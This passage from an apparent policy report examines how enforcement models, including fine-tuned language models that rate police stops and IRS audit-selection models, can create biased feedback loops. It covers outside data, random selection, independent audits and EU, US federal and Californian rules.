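2. They matched state records of speeding stops to the drivers by licence number and time. For each ticket, they then picked the reading that had probably led to it, giving preference to roads where the speed limit matched the one the police had written down.
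3. They found 45.7% of the drivers in Florida's voter records, which include self-reported race. They used these drivers to train a model that inferred the race of the others, mainly from photographs, names and home locations.
4. They compared the chance of a ticket for white and minority drivers travelling at the same speed, at the same time and in the same place.

Minority drivers were 24% to 33% more likely to get a ticket and paid 23% to 34% more in fines, depending on the estimation method. The absolute gap was small, at most about one extra ticket per 28 years of full-time driving, because these drivers were not speeding in most of the readings.

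Accident and reoffending rates were similar for both groups, so Aggarwal and colleagues infer by elimination that the likely cause is animus against minorities. An agency does not need to establish the cause before acting, because either way a model trained on these tickets to predict speeding would learn a difference in driving that does not exist.

The study includes only about 1,400 tickets. Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025) notes that Lyft drivers have an incentive to avoid violations and speed less than others, so the size of the gap might be different for other motorists. Mistakes in inferring race would probably shrink the measured gap because they mix the two groups.

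Because the study compares drivers in the same place, it cannot show whether police watch some neighbourhoods more closely than others, which is the part of enforcement that drives the loop between North and South. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) tested for this difference in ten American cities. Cambridge Mobile Telematics, a company that records how people drive, supplied data on about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers. For each police beat (a small patrol area), Cai and colleagues compared the share of driving time spent at least 15 kilometres per hour over the limit with the number of speeding stops.

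Speeding was almost unrelated to the racial make-up of a police beat (a correlation of 0.04), but enforcement was often related to it. On average, a beat where 75% of residents were non-white had about 20% more speeding stops than one where 75% were white, after adjusting for how people drove. In Mesa, Arizona, the mostly non-white beat had nearly three times as many stops, while in Houston it had about 45% fewer, although the Houston result disappeared under a different statistical model. In every city, police made more than half their speeding stops in very small neighbourhoods that together held a tenth of the population, so moving a few patrols could change who gets stopped across the city.

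The company's customers were not a random sample of drivers. To correct for this, it estimated the driving time in beat j as

μ_j = Σ a_ij × p_i

where a_ij is the average time that customers living in beat i spend driving in beat j each day, p_i is the population of beat i, and the sum runs over all the beats. A neighbourhood with few customers thus counts according to its population. This does not help if customers drive more carefully than their neighbours, and by different amounts in different places. Cai and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with data from another company, TomTom, and got broadly similar results, with a somewhat larger average gap.

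Using such data can compromise people's privacy. Phone location data can be precise to 10 metres, and companies often collect them without people's awareness or explicit consent, according to *The tradeoff between the utility and risk of location data* (2019). The Lyft study also needed names, dates of birth, photographs and home locations. Its public data are heavily redacted, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the matching. Cai and colleagues received only totals for each beat, which protected drivers better but prevented any comparison of individuals by race. Totals are enough to check a model that ranks districts. An agency that held the individual records could use them to choose its next targets, so it is safer for another body to keep them and release only the totals.

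### Lawyers' judgements of police stops

Phone data can show speed, but not whether an officer had a good reason to stop someone. An assessor needs people outside the agency to judge that from the records. In *Prose and Cons*, Abrams and Choi used such judgements to fine-tune a language model on police files.

Abrams and Choi's data cover about a million pedestrian stops in a large American city between 2012 and 2023. The officer wrote a short account of the reasons for each stop. American law allows a stop only if the officer can point to specific facts that suggest a crime. Under an agreement that followed a lawsuit against the city, the plaintiffs' attorneys read a random sample of these accounts and reached a clear verdict on 41,332 of them. They found that 80.3% of these stops met the standard. Abrams and Choi fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on four fifths of the verdicts and held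 back a tenth to test it.

| Who judged the stops | Agreement with the plaintiffs' attorneys |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 90.1% |
| Llama 3.2, a much smaller model, fine-tuned | 87.9% |
| The city's own attorney (on 1,311 stops) | 87.0% |
| Logistic regression, a simple statistical model | 83.4% |
| GPT-5.2, a newer model, with detailed instructions only | 81.5% |
| A trained law student | 77.0% |

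The model's 90.1% accuracy compares with about 80% for a program that called every stop legal, so fine-tuning roughly halved the errors. The model did not outperform lawyers at law, because it learned to imitate one side of a lawsuit, and the city's attorney had reasons to disagree with that side. It was still useful for spotting hard cases. The two sides agreed on 96% of the stops where the model was most confident and 65% of those where it was least confident. It was 95% accurate on the 85% of cases where its confidence was highest, so a department could send the rest to human reviewers.

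Abrams and Choi then applied the model to all the stops. After accounting for the officer, place and time, they found that the share of stops that were illegal was 1.6 percentage points higher for Black men than for white men, with Hispanic men left out of both groups.

Outside labels can correct an officer's judgement about whether a stop was justified. An officer who files a stop presumably thinks it was, so a model trained on the officers' view would treat all million stops as examples of suspicious behaviour. With the attorneys' labels, a department could leave out the fifth that did not show any. The labels come from a random sample of all recorded stops. Abrams and Choi explain that court opinions would be a worse source, because few stops reach a judge and judges may describe the facts in ways that support their rulings.

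But the labels cannot correct for officers' choices about whom to stop. Suppose police make 900 stops in one district and 100 in another that has the same amount of crime, and a fifth of the stops in each are illegal. Removing the illegal ones leaves 720 and 80, which is still nine to one. Abrams and Choi acknowledge that they have no data on people whom officers could lawfully have stopped but didn't. This gap matters little for auditing the stops that took place, as they point out, but it matters a great deal for a model that predicts where to send officers next. A legal stop also doesn't show that the person committed a crime, and officers found contraband in only 7.7% of the stops in the labelled sample.

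The officers also wrote the accounts that the attorneys read. If they describe Black men less favourably in the same circumstances, some illegal stops will look legal, and the true racial gap will be larger than 1.6 points. Abrams and Choi think officers rarely invent facts, partly because they have faced few consequences for illegal stops. That could change if a department used the model's output to discipline officers, who might learn to write more convincing accounts instead of making fewer illegal stops. Abrams and Choi suggest that drafting tools such as Axon's could supply the text for a model like theirs. One language model would then be classifying text generated by another, and a well-phrased draft could make an illegal stop look legal.

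In New York, where a court-appointed monitor oversees police stops, reviews of body-camera footage in recent years found that officers had failed to document between 27% and 41% of stops. Voigt, Camp and colleagues (2026), in *What Can AI Tell Us About NYPD Street Stops?*, trained models on transcripts of the footage to find undocumented stops. Using verdicts from the monitor's team and retired judges on 2,858 encounters, the models could tell a stop from a casual encounter about 80% of the time, the researchers write in Vital City. Among properly documented stops, the researchers found little or no racial difference in whether officers had followed the constitution. Among stops that officers had logged as casual encounters, the estimated probability of a constitutional breach was 16% to 26% higher for Black and Hispanic people. Labels on filed reports alone would not have shown this difference.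 Footage doesn't depend on the officer's written account, but it still covers only the places officers went.

### Whether to train, reweight or test

An agency with a good outside source can use it in three ways, and using it in one way can spoil it for another.

The most ambitious use of data the agency did not select is to train the model on it. A food inspectorate could predict confirmed cases of food poisoning instead of inspectors' citations, which would stop inspectors' habits from entering through the labels. But the agency would need many individual cases that it can match to businesses, and the model will learn the source's gaps, such as missing cases where customers never saw a doctor. To detect those gaps, the agency would need a second source, as Cai and colleagues had, because any cases held back from the first source for testing would have the same gaps.

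Reweighting requires only a total for each district. If outside data indicate 100 violations in North and 100 in South, the agency can count each of North's 30 recorded violations as about 3.3 and each of South's ten as ten, so that the districts carry equal weight. Like weighting discoveries by the chance of a patrol, this is unstable where records are few and useless where there are none. It also magnifies any skew within South's records, for instance if inspectors there found only the most visible violations. Reweighting can also work in tests and then fail in use, as it did in Amsterdam's pilot.

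The least demanding use of outside data is to reserve it for testing. After each retraining, an assessor compares the model's predictions for each district with the outside measure. If the gap keeps widening while the outside measure stays stable, a feedback loop is a likely cause. A constant gap could come from inherited bias or from a loop that preserves an old skew. The test doesn't correct the model, and it loses its value if developers adjust the model until it passes, because they are then indirectly training on the test data.

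Most agencies should first use outside data for testing. Few outside sources are detailed enough to train a model, and an agency that trains on its only such source can no longer tell whether the training worked. If the test shows a gap and every district still has a reasonable number of records, reweighting is worth trying, but the agency needs a different source or a later round of outside data to check the result.

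For many violations, such as broken taillights, there is no outside data on where they occur. Speeding accounted for 65% of traffic stops in Oklahoma City but only 3% in Chicago. When Cai and colleagues counted traffic stops of every kind, police beats with more non-white residents had more stops in all ten cities, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. They could not tell how much of this came from differences in policing and how much from differences in violations.

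## Selecting some cases at random

An agency with no outside data on a violation can collect its own independent data by choosing some cases at random and having officials examine them whatever the model predicts. The results show how common violations are among the cases the model would not have selected. When every inspector went to North, 100 businesses in South were still breaking the rules, and the agency's records could not show it. Twenty random visits to South would have found about two of them.

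Every case needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. A supervisor who picks a few cases that look unusual is not selecting at random, because nobody knows what chance the other cases had. A computer should make the draw and log the chances, and officials should not be able to swap an awkward case for an easier one.

### Keeping the random cases apart

Mixing the random results with all the others wastes much of their value. In the urn with crime rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, A's fair share is 47.6%, but the loop eventually sends every patrol to B. Suppose the force now sends 10% of its patrols to an area chosen by coin toss, lets the urn direct the rest, and adds every discovery to the urn. If x is A's share of the balls, A receives a share v = 0.9x + 0.05 of the patrols. The urn settles where

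x = 0.10v / (0.10v + 0.11(1 − v))

This gives an x of about 0.30, so the random patrols raise A's long-run share of the records from zero to about 30%, still far below 47.6%. The increase is even smaller when the areas differ more.

| Patrols sent to a random area | A's share of records when the rates are 10% and 11% | A's share of records when the rates are 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
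| 1% | 5% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 30% | 4% |
| 50% | 45% | 18% |
| 100% (the fair share) | 47.6% | 30% |

The other patrols still follow the old counts, and their records dominate the combined data. To avoid this, the force can analyse the random patrols separately. These are split evenly between A and B, so their discoveries occur in the ratio of 10 to 11 regardless of where the other patrols go. Alternatively, the force can pool all the discoveries and weight each by one divided by the chance of a patrol going to that area. The random patrols guarantee each area at least 5% of all patrols, so no discovery has a weight above 20.

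The number of random cases matters more than their percentage. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two rates at the usual 5% significance level, the force needs about

n = 7.85 × [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)] / (p_A − p_B)²

random visits to each area, where p_A and p_B are the two rates. Telling 10% from 11% takes about 14,700 visits per area, while telling 10% from 20% takes about 200. An agency that makes 400 visits per round and reserves a tenth of them for the lottery gets 20 random visits per district. It would need ten rounds to tell 10% from 20%, and about 735 to tell 10% from 11%.

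An assessor seldom needs to tell 10% from 11%, though. Finding out whether the model is badly wrong is usually more urgent, and a few hundred random visits are often enough for that. With 200 random visits to each area, the force would expect about 20 discoveries in A and 22 in B, which would put A's share of the crime between roughly 33% and 63%. That range is too wide to show which area has more crime, but it clearly contradicts records that put A's share at 5%.

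### The IRS's National Research Program

Much of the evidence on the IRS relies on random tax audits from its National Research Program (NRP). NRP examiners check a return almost line by line, while an ordinary audit covers particular issues. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), the IRS mainly uses the results to estimate the tax gap (the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay voluntarily and on time), estimate improper payments of tax credits, and update the models that select returns for ordinary audits.

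Agencies can guard against a feedback loop by updating their models with randomly selected cases. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS's traditional scoring model learns from random tax audits, not from those prompted by its scores, so its mistakes cannot influence which audits it learns from.

The IRS has been without such data before. Political pressure ended a similar program in the 1990s, and the first NRP sample covered tax year 2001. The National Taxpayer Advocate's *2026 Purple Book* (2025), a set of proposals to Congress from an independent office within the IRS, argues that the interruption left the agency with outdated selection formulas. These formulas probably led to more audits of compliant people and less revenue, though the Advocate gives no figures.

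### Combining random and targeted tax audits

Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, asked whether one selection process could both find unpaid tax and measure it accurately. They used results from random tax audits for 2006 to 2014. Each year, a simulated agency chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns and saw the results for only those 600, after a one-year delay. It chose at random for the first two years and then retrained a random forest on all the results it had seen. The researchers knew the result for every return, so they could check the agency's estimate of the average error on all returns.

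One design simply picked the returns with the highest predictions, and another picked a tenth of its returns at random. Henderson and colleagues also designed a weighted lottery, which they call Adaptive Bin Sampling:

1. The model predicts how much tax is missing from each return. The agency can select some of the highest outright.
2. It sorts the remaining returns into bins with similar predictions.
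3. It draws a bin, with better odds for bins with high predictions, and then draws a return from that bin at random.
4. It weights each result by one divided by that return's chance of selection.

In the table, bias is how far the estimate was from the truth on average, and spread is the standard deviation across 20 runs on different subsets of the data.

| Design | Tax found | Bias | Spread | No-change rate |
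|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| A tenth at random, estimate from the model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| A tenth at random, estimate from that tenth only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Weighted lottery, first setting | $41.5 million | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Weighted lottery, second setting | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
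| Entirely random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Making a tenth of the selections random cut the bias from 16.4% to 6.1% and reduced the tax found by about 5%. The weighted lottery nearly eliminated the bias and reduced the tax found by 5% to 7%. These losses may be partly noise, since the confidence intervals for tax found overlap in every design except the entirely random one, which found 71% less tax.

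The lottery's estimates were unbiased but had a much larger spread, because one big error on a return with a 1% chance of selection counts a hundred times. The random tenth, analysed alone, had an even larger spread because it contained only about 60 returns a year. Henderson and colleagues regard estimates without a guarantee against bias as unacceptable for many public purposes, which is debatable at this sample size. With bias and spread combined, the typical error was about 10% for the model's estimate with a random tenth, 19% for pure targeting and 25% for the better lottery.

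The best argument for the lottery is that an agency can calculate its margin of error from the selection chances and the results. A sample ten times as large would cut the spread of the better lottery to about 8%. The researchers could measure the 6.1% bias only because they already had the right answer. A real agency would not have that answer, so it could not tell how large its own bias was.

Pure targeting found more tax than the urn model might suggest. Henderson and colleagues suggest that the targeting model's mistakes and yearly changes in the returns led to some accidental exploration, and they warn that this may not be enough in a larger population. Their simulation also had better data than most agencies have, because it began with two years of random selection and every result came from a thorough research examination. It is therefore weak evidence that an agency starting from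 skewed records could do without random cases.

### A research sample that AI helps to choose

The IRS now uses AI to choose its research sample, which has become much smaller. GAO reports that the NRP sample fell from about 14,200 returns for tax year 2015 to 3,400 for 2016, which roughly doubles the sampling error. For 2019 the IRS drew 4,000 returns in the traditional way and another 4,000 with AI models that predict the risk and size of an error. The AI-selected returns form two separate samples:

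- AI Sample 1 has 1,500 returns. The IRS groups returns by how much they might reveal about errors that are new or that it has not seen recently, then draws at random from each group. Every return has a chance of selection.
- AI Sample 2 has 2,500 returns, which the IRS selects because they are more likely to lead to a large change in tax.

Only AI Sample 1 is designed to represent all taxpayers. AI Sample 2 has much the same problem as ordinary enforcement records, because a model's predictions largely determine which returns are in it. If the IRS treated all 4,000 returns as one random sample, it would repeat the mistake of pooling every discovery in the urn.

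Small samples also put pressure on agencies to add ordinary enforcement records. The redesigned sample has included fewer than 500 returns a year that claim the EITC, compared with more than 2,500 before, so it would be harder to repeat the research on racial disparities. To fill such gaps, the IRS is exploring ways to combine random and ordinary tax audits. This could work if the IRS accounts for how it selected the ordinary audits. Otherwise, the selection bias that its independent measure is meant to reveal would affect the measure itself.

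GAO criticised the IRS for abandoning the traditional method after tax year 2019 without a plan for evaluating its replacement. Officials intended to judge the new samples partly by their no-change rates and average tax adjustments. Those measures suit a program meant to collect tax, but a research sample that found errors on nearly every return could misrepresent taxpayers as a whole. A better test would be whether AI Sample 1, once weighted, gives the same overall estimate as the traditional sample for 2019, the only year that has both.

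By August 2025, the IRS had completed much of the documentation GAO had requested, according to GAO's updates. It also had a partial evaluation plan, which included comparing predicted and actual no-change rates. But work on a process for validating the models was on hold.

Recent results are scarce too. Johnson notes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the latest projections still draw on tax audits for 2014 to 2016, and that an update due in fall 2025 has been delayed. Projections that assume people comply at the same rates as a decade ago cannot show whether compliance has changed. In September 2026, GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) still gave 2022 as the latest tax year with an estimate of the total tax owed. The IRS's chief executive, Frank Bisignano, has questioned how useful the tax gap estimates are.

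The agency's examination and collection staff also fell, from 27,217 in late 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections*. The division whose examiners conduct the research audits paused new examinations from March to September 2025, according to The Fiscal Times' *IRS Audit Revenue Drops 35% Following Trump’s Staffing Cuts* (2026). If the pause included research audits, it will also delay the data for future models.

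### Random files for a language model

The same method works for a language model that ranks case files. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 files a year and its officials have time to examine 1,000. They examine the 900 that the model ranks highest and 100 drawn at random from the remaining 9,100. They find violations in 360 of the top-ranked files and three of the random ones.

Each randomly selected file represents 91 low-ranked files, so the three violations suggest that about 273 low-ranked files contain a violation. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 60 to 780, but without the random files the agency would have no estimate.

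The agency also needs to account for the selection chances if it fine-tunes its next model on these results. Violations appear in 36% of the 1,000 examined files, but the weighted estimate for all 10,000 is only 6.3%, so a model trained on the unweighted files would learn a rate nearly six times too high. With weighting, however, three violations would each count 91 times, and the model could learn to look for whatever wording those three files happen to share. Because there are so few random files, the agency should keep them for testing until it has several years' worth.

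The agency should mix the randomly selected files in with the others so that officials cannot tell them apart, and it should hide the model's scores, summaries and reasons for all of them. Officials who see a low score may skim the file, find nothing and so confirm the score. They also need the original documents, since the model's summary may omit a detail that the model missed.

If an agency has files only on businesses it has visited or received complaints about, selecting files at random will miss all other businesses. In that case, the agency should also select some cases at random from a complete register of businesses.

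*Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (Engstrom and Ho, 2020) proposes a related safeguard called prospective benchmarking. An agency that adopts an AI tool has officials continue to decide a random set of cases without it. Comparing these with the AI-assisted cases shows how the tool changes decisions. If a police force uses AI to draft its reports, the benchmark cases would also keep supplying recent reports in officers' own words, so the force would not have to train later models on ever older ones.

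Prospective benchmarking may not reveal violations that both the officials and the model miss. If officials working without AI still choose which files to examine, their results have selective labels too. For example, both the officials and the model might overlook mislabelled allergens. The agency can address both problems by having officials examine some of the benchmark cases whether or not they would have chosen them. The benchmark may also become less useful over time, because officials who use the tool on other cases can start to favour the same kinds of cases it does. Assigning some officials to work entirely without the tool would help.

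### Burdens, lost revenue and biased examiners

Random selection means examining people whom nobody suspects of anything. The National Taxpayer Advocate calls them "guinea pigs" who may have to pay for professional help, spend time gathering documents and endure the stress. In Henderson and colleagues' simulation, 53.1% of random tax audits found no substantial error, but so did 36.5% of targeted ones. Making a tenth of the selections random added about 11 such audits a year among 600.

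The Advocate recommends compensating people when a random tax audit leads to no change. She also suggests that Congress consider waiving the tax, interest and penalties for people whose audits do find that they owe more, unless they committed fraud. This might make them more forthcoming. A 1995 proposal in Congress would have provided a tax credit of up to $3,000. Paying that much to half of a sample of 1,500 people would cost the IRS about $2.3 million a year, which seems a fair price for a measurement that benefits every other taxpayer.

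The loss of revenue is a stronger objection when an agency has few staff. Shaw's *Machine Learning May Improve Audit Efficiency, Study Finds* describes a 2022 event at which IRS researcher Alan Plumley said that the random sample had shrunk by 43% but made up a growing share of all tax audits, because the total fell faster. The estimates were getting worse while random cases took up more of the IRS's capacity to collect revenue. Plumley also argued that the IRS should select cases by revenue per dollar of cost. Henderson and colleagues' simulation did not account for cost, and line-by-line examinations are expensive, so selecting a tenth of cases at random would probably reduce the IRS's revenue from tax audits by more than 5%.

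Henderson replied that putting the budget first could lead the IRS to stop auditing some income groups even though people in them misreport. This nearly happened with high earners in Black and colleagues' fixed-budget simulation. An agency short of staff has good reason to keep its random sample small, but if it drops the sample altogether, it will eventually be unable to tell whether its targeting still works.

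Random selection also doesn't correct for examiners' mistakes. GAO reports that NRP examiners found individual underreporting worth $145 billion a year for 2014 to 2016. The IRS raised this to $278 billion after estimating what a hypothetical best examiner would have found. The adjustment relies on differences between examiners, so it cannot account for underreporting that all of them miss. In one pilot, specialists in wealthy taxpayers and the usual NRP examiners separately reviewed returns with incomes above $30 million, and the two groups generally identified different issues. A model trained on NRP results may therefore still underestimate evasion by the very rich.

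An agency can even out differences in strictness by also assigning inspectors at random. If strict inspectors cover North and lenient ones cover South, North will look worse even when the businesses are chosen at random. Giving each inspector random cases from both districts makes the comparison fair. Random assignment does not correct for a prejudice that all the inspectors share. For that, the agency needs outsiders to judge a sample of the evidence, preferably without seeing names or addresses.

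### Where random selection is acceptable

The law rules out random selection for some of the most intrusive kinds of enforcement. American police need specific facts that suggest a crime before they stop a pedestrian, so they cannot stop people at random. In *Delaware v. Prouse* (1979), the US Supreme Court also barred police from stopping individual drivers at random just to check their licence and registration. But in *Michigan v. Sitz* (1990), it allowed sobriety checkpoints that stop every driver.

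The rules for inspecting businesses are looser. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court required a warrant for workplace safety inspections when the owner refuses entry, but it accepted that a general plan based on neutral criteria could justify the warrant without evidence against that particular business. Random selection fits the requirement of neutral criteria better than an inspector's hunch.

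Random selection must be legal, but legality alone is not enough to justify it. The case for it is strongest where an examination is routine and does little harm to someone who has done nothing wrong.

| Type of enforcement | Is random selection acceptable? | What can supplement or replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files or tips without contacting anyone | Yes | A second reader who does not see the score |
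| Routine business inspections | Yes, where the law allows visits without suspicion | Inspecting every business in turn, as Chicago does with restaurants |
| Tax audits | Yes, in small samples and with compensation | Records from employers and banks |
| Benefit checks | Yes, if payments continue during the check | Reviews of documents the agency already holds |
| Police patrols | Yes for places, no for people | Victim surveys and calls from the public |
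| Stops, searches and immigration arrests | No | Location data, and outside review of a random sample of recorded stops |

Benefit checks need particular care because a delayed payment can leave a family without money for rent. Sweden's roughly 1,000 random investigations show that a benefit agency can collect a random sample. A missing reply should be recorded as missing, not as fraud.

Random patrols are useful only if the force controls what officers do when they arrive. If officers choose whom to stop, the records will still reflect their suspicions, even though a computer chose the street. The force could instead have them complete a fixed checklist of visible problems, such as broken windows or abandoned cars. It could then compare streets fairly on those problems, but not on drug possession or other hidden offences.

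Where officials may act only on suspicion, they can still use a lottery to choose among cases that meet the legal standard. If 500 leads justify an investigation and detectives have time for 200, they could take the 100 most serious and draw the other 100 at random from the remaining 400. The agency could use the results to check whether the model ranks those leads well, but it would learn nothing about people who never became leads. Urgent cases should stay out of the draw, because an agency should not leave a child in danger to test its model.

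## Auditing the system independently and acting on the findings

Random cases and outside data can show that a model is wrong, but they rarely show why. A three-to-one split between North and South looks the same whether inspectors created it years ago or the model renewed it last month. To tell the difference, an auditor has to reconstruct how the model and the records changed each other, and much of the evidence for that disappears unless the agency decides in advance to keep it.

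### Records an auditor needs

| What the agency should keep | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Every version of the model, with its prompts and the documents it could retrieve | Run old and new versions on the same cases |
| The score of every eligible case, including those nobody examined | See which cases the model passed over |
| What prompted each examination | Separate the model's leads from complaints, random draws and officials' own choices |
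| Who or what wrote each label and text | Find model-written material in the training data |
| The date each record entered training, and the versions trained on it | Rebuild any training set and leave records out |

An agency can easily lose the scores its model gave to cases that were never examined, because nobody needs them once the inspections are over. Without those scores, an auditor cannot tell whether the model did not recommend visits to South or officials did not make the visits it recommended.

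An agency that rents a language model may be unable to keep old versions, because vendors replace them. It can instead run a fixed set of test files through the model before and after each change and store the outputs. It should also store the prompts, because in the audit of social service case notes, changing only the prompt greatly widened the largest gap between groups.

### Four tests, starting with the cheapest

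The auditor draws perhaps 300 records at random from those added at the latest retraining and finds out what led to each one. If none began with the model's output, the true share is probably below 1%, which is too small for retraining to drive much of a feedback loop. Any bias is then mostly inherited. For a system that uses retrieval, the auditor traces the documents that were added to the model's prompts.

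**An auditor can score the same files with every version of the model.** If the scores of old files from South keep falling, retraining has changed how the model treats South. That change may be correct if violations there fell, so the auditor also compares each version with random cases from the same period. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists feedback loops among the causes of distribution shift, in which a model's new data no longer resemble its training data. Software that detects such shifts could catch a runaway loop, but it would miss one that preserves an old skew, because each round of data would resemble the last.

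**Retraining the model on altered records** lets auditors estimate how much the loop contributes. The first 400 visits found 30 violations in North and 10 in South. Suppose the model then directs another 400 visits and the agency retrains it on both rounds. The table gives North's share of the recorded violations under two of the rules for turning records into visits.

| Second-round records used in retraining | Visits in proportion to records | All visits to the top district |
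|---|---|---|
| All of them | 75% | 87.5% |
| None | 75% | 87.5% before, 75% after |
| Results of 400 random visits instead | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Leaving out the second round of records detects the amplifying loop, because North's share drops from 87.5% to 75%. It doesn't detect the loop under the proportional rule, because the new records repeat the old split and removing them leaves North's share unchanged. Replacing the second round with random visits detects both loops. Random visits would find about 20 violations in each district and lower North's share to 62.5%, so a model that stays at 75% is preserving the skew.

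An agency with only 40 random visits could count each one ten times, but it would expect just two violations per district, so it would have to pool many rounds. Fine-tuning also varies from run to run, as Roe and colleagues found. The auditor should therefore retrain a language model several times on each set of records and check that the results differ more between sets than between repeats.

Agencies should remove their own actions from a model's inputs, because these can create a feedback loop even without retraining. Hurricane Score, an algorithm used by ICE, the immigration enforcement agency, rated from one to five how likely people in a monitoring program were to abscond. In *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance*, the immigration lawyer Mackler (2026) explains that one input was how closely ICE already monitored the person. Closer monitoring made a high score more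 likely, and a high score could justify still closer monitoring.

In a hypothetical example, a person's other details give a score of three, close monitoring adds one point, and ICE closely monitors anyone who scores four. Someone placed under close monitoring for any reason would then stay there, while a person with otherwise identical details who was never closely monitored would score three. An auditor can detect this by rescoring everyone as if ICE monitored them all equally. Any drop in a score would show how much of it came from ICE's own decisions, though it would not prove an error, since officers may have had good reasons for the closer monitoring.

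### Results that should stop retraining or the whole system

The agency and the auditor should agree on thresholds before they see any results. They also need to allow for chance. If they test 20 districts at the usual 5% significance level, they can expect an average of one false alarm per retraining. If they act only when a district fails twice in a row, on fresh cases each time, they can expect about one every 20 retrainings.

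| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Random cases reveal a skew, but no new records trace back to the model | Correct the target, labels or old data |
| The loop maintains or widens a gap, but the agency still has good data on every district | Reweight the records or train on random cases, then test again before release |
| Two new versions in a row are further from the random results than the version before | Halt retraining, stop adding records to retrieval and restore the last sound version |
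| The agency cannot say where its training records came from | Halt retraining until it can |
| The gap survives correction, or the model does no better than a simple rota | Withdraw the model |
| The model is causing serious harm, such as wrongful arrests or stopped benefits | Withdraw it at once and investigate afterwards |

These responses follow from how loops work, and no published study appears to have tested them in an enforcement agency.

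Halting retraining stops the model from learning more from its own effects, but the frozen model could keep the old split of visits indefinitely, so a halt needs a deadline. Withdrawing the model leaves the records uncorrected. If the agency went back to planning visits from its past counts, it would still be using the 70 violations in North and 10 in South.

### European, federal and Californian rules

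The European Union's AI Act is unusual in addressing feedback loops by name. Article 15(4) of the 2024 text, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must prevent, or at least minimise, loops in which a system's "possibly biased outputs" affect the data it later receives, and must take suitable steps against any that remain.

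This requirement does not yet apply. It was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July 2026 the European Union postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in policing, migration control and public benefits. A system already in use by then has to comply only if its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public authority could therefore use an existing system for 32 months after the requirement takes effect without complying. In the earlier example of a police force that retrains monthly on its latest records alone, 32 months is long enough for a one-point difference in crime rates to move an area's share of patrols from half to more than 95%.

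The article's scope is also uncertain. The phrase "continue to learn" clearly fits a model that updates itself in use, but it may not fit one that an agency retrains once a year and releases as a new version. A model with fixed weights that retrieves last month's reports does not learn in the ordinary sense. Planned retraining may not trigger a fresh assessment either. In *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, the definition of "substantial modification" covers only changes that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment. Annex III does not list routine food inspections, and a recital says that tax authorities' administrative systems should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems.

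The 2026 amendments make some audits easier. The new Article 4a allows agencies, in exceptional cases, to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". It does not require them to check for bias, and they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. But an auditor who suspects a slow loop needs comparable figures for every version of the model, so the agency should calculate each group's totals before deleting the data.

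In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for US federal agencies using "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. FedScoop lists these practices as testing before deployment, impact assessments, monitoring for harm, staff training, fail-safes, appeals and a way for users to give feedback. Agencies had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact system that did not comply by 3 April 2026.

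Monitoring for harm could uncover a loop, but none of these practices is specific to loops. The definition of high-impact AI creates a larger gap, because a tool that only suggests which files to open first may not be the principal basis for any decision about a person, even though it determines which violations the agency records.

California's SB 524, which took effect on 1 January 2026, covers only police reports, but it comes closer to preserving the evidence needed to audit a feedback loop. Officers who use AI to write a report must disclose this in the report and sign to confirm that its facts are correct. The police department must keep the AI's first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a record of who used the tool and what footage the tool was given.

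Those drafts would help in the earlier example, where transcription errors made shouting seem more common on noisy streets. An auditor would see that officers had deleted mentions of shouting from 80 of 150 drafts on noisy streets but only 16 of 70 on quiet ones, and would suspect transcription errors. SB 524 does not require a department to record what sent the officer to the scene or whether the report later trained a model, so an auditor would need to get those details elsewhere.

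### What inspectors and reporters found

In September 2026 TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax, reported on how the IRS follows the memorandum. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that only one of the five AI use cases TIGTA reviewed had documents describing how staff had tested it. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) adds that the IRS had not yet assessed the risks of some uses.

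IRS managers told TIGTA that their staff had checked the data for these systems. They acknowledged that better documentation would probably improve decisions about risk, but they had not made it a priority. The finding does not prove that the IRS skipped the tests, and five cases are weak evidence about the agency's other systems. But for an audit of a feedback loop, an unrecorded test is nearly as bad as no test, because the auditor has to compare this year's results with earlier ones. The IRS agreed with TIGTA's recommendations, said it had already adopted standard procedures for checking data, and promised impact assessments of its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026.

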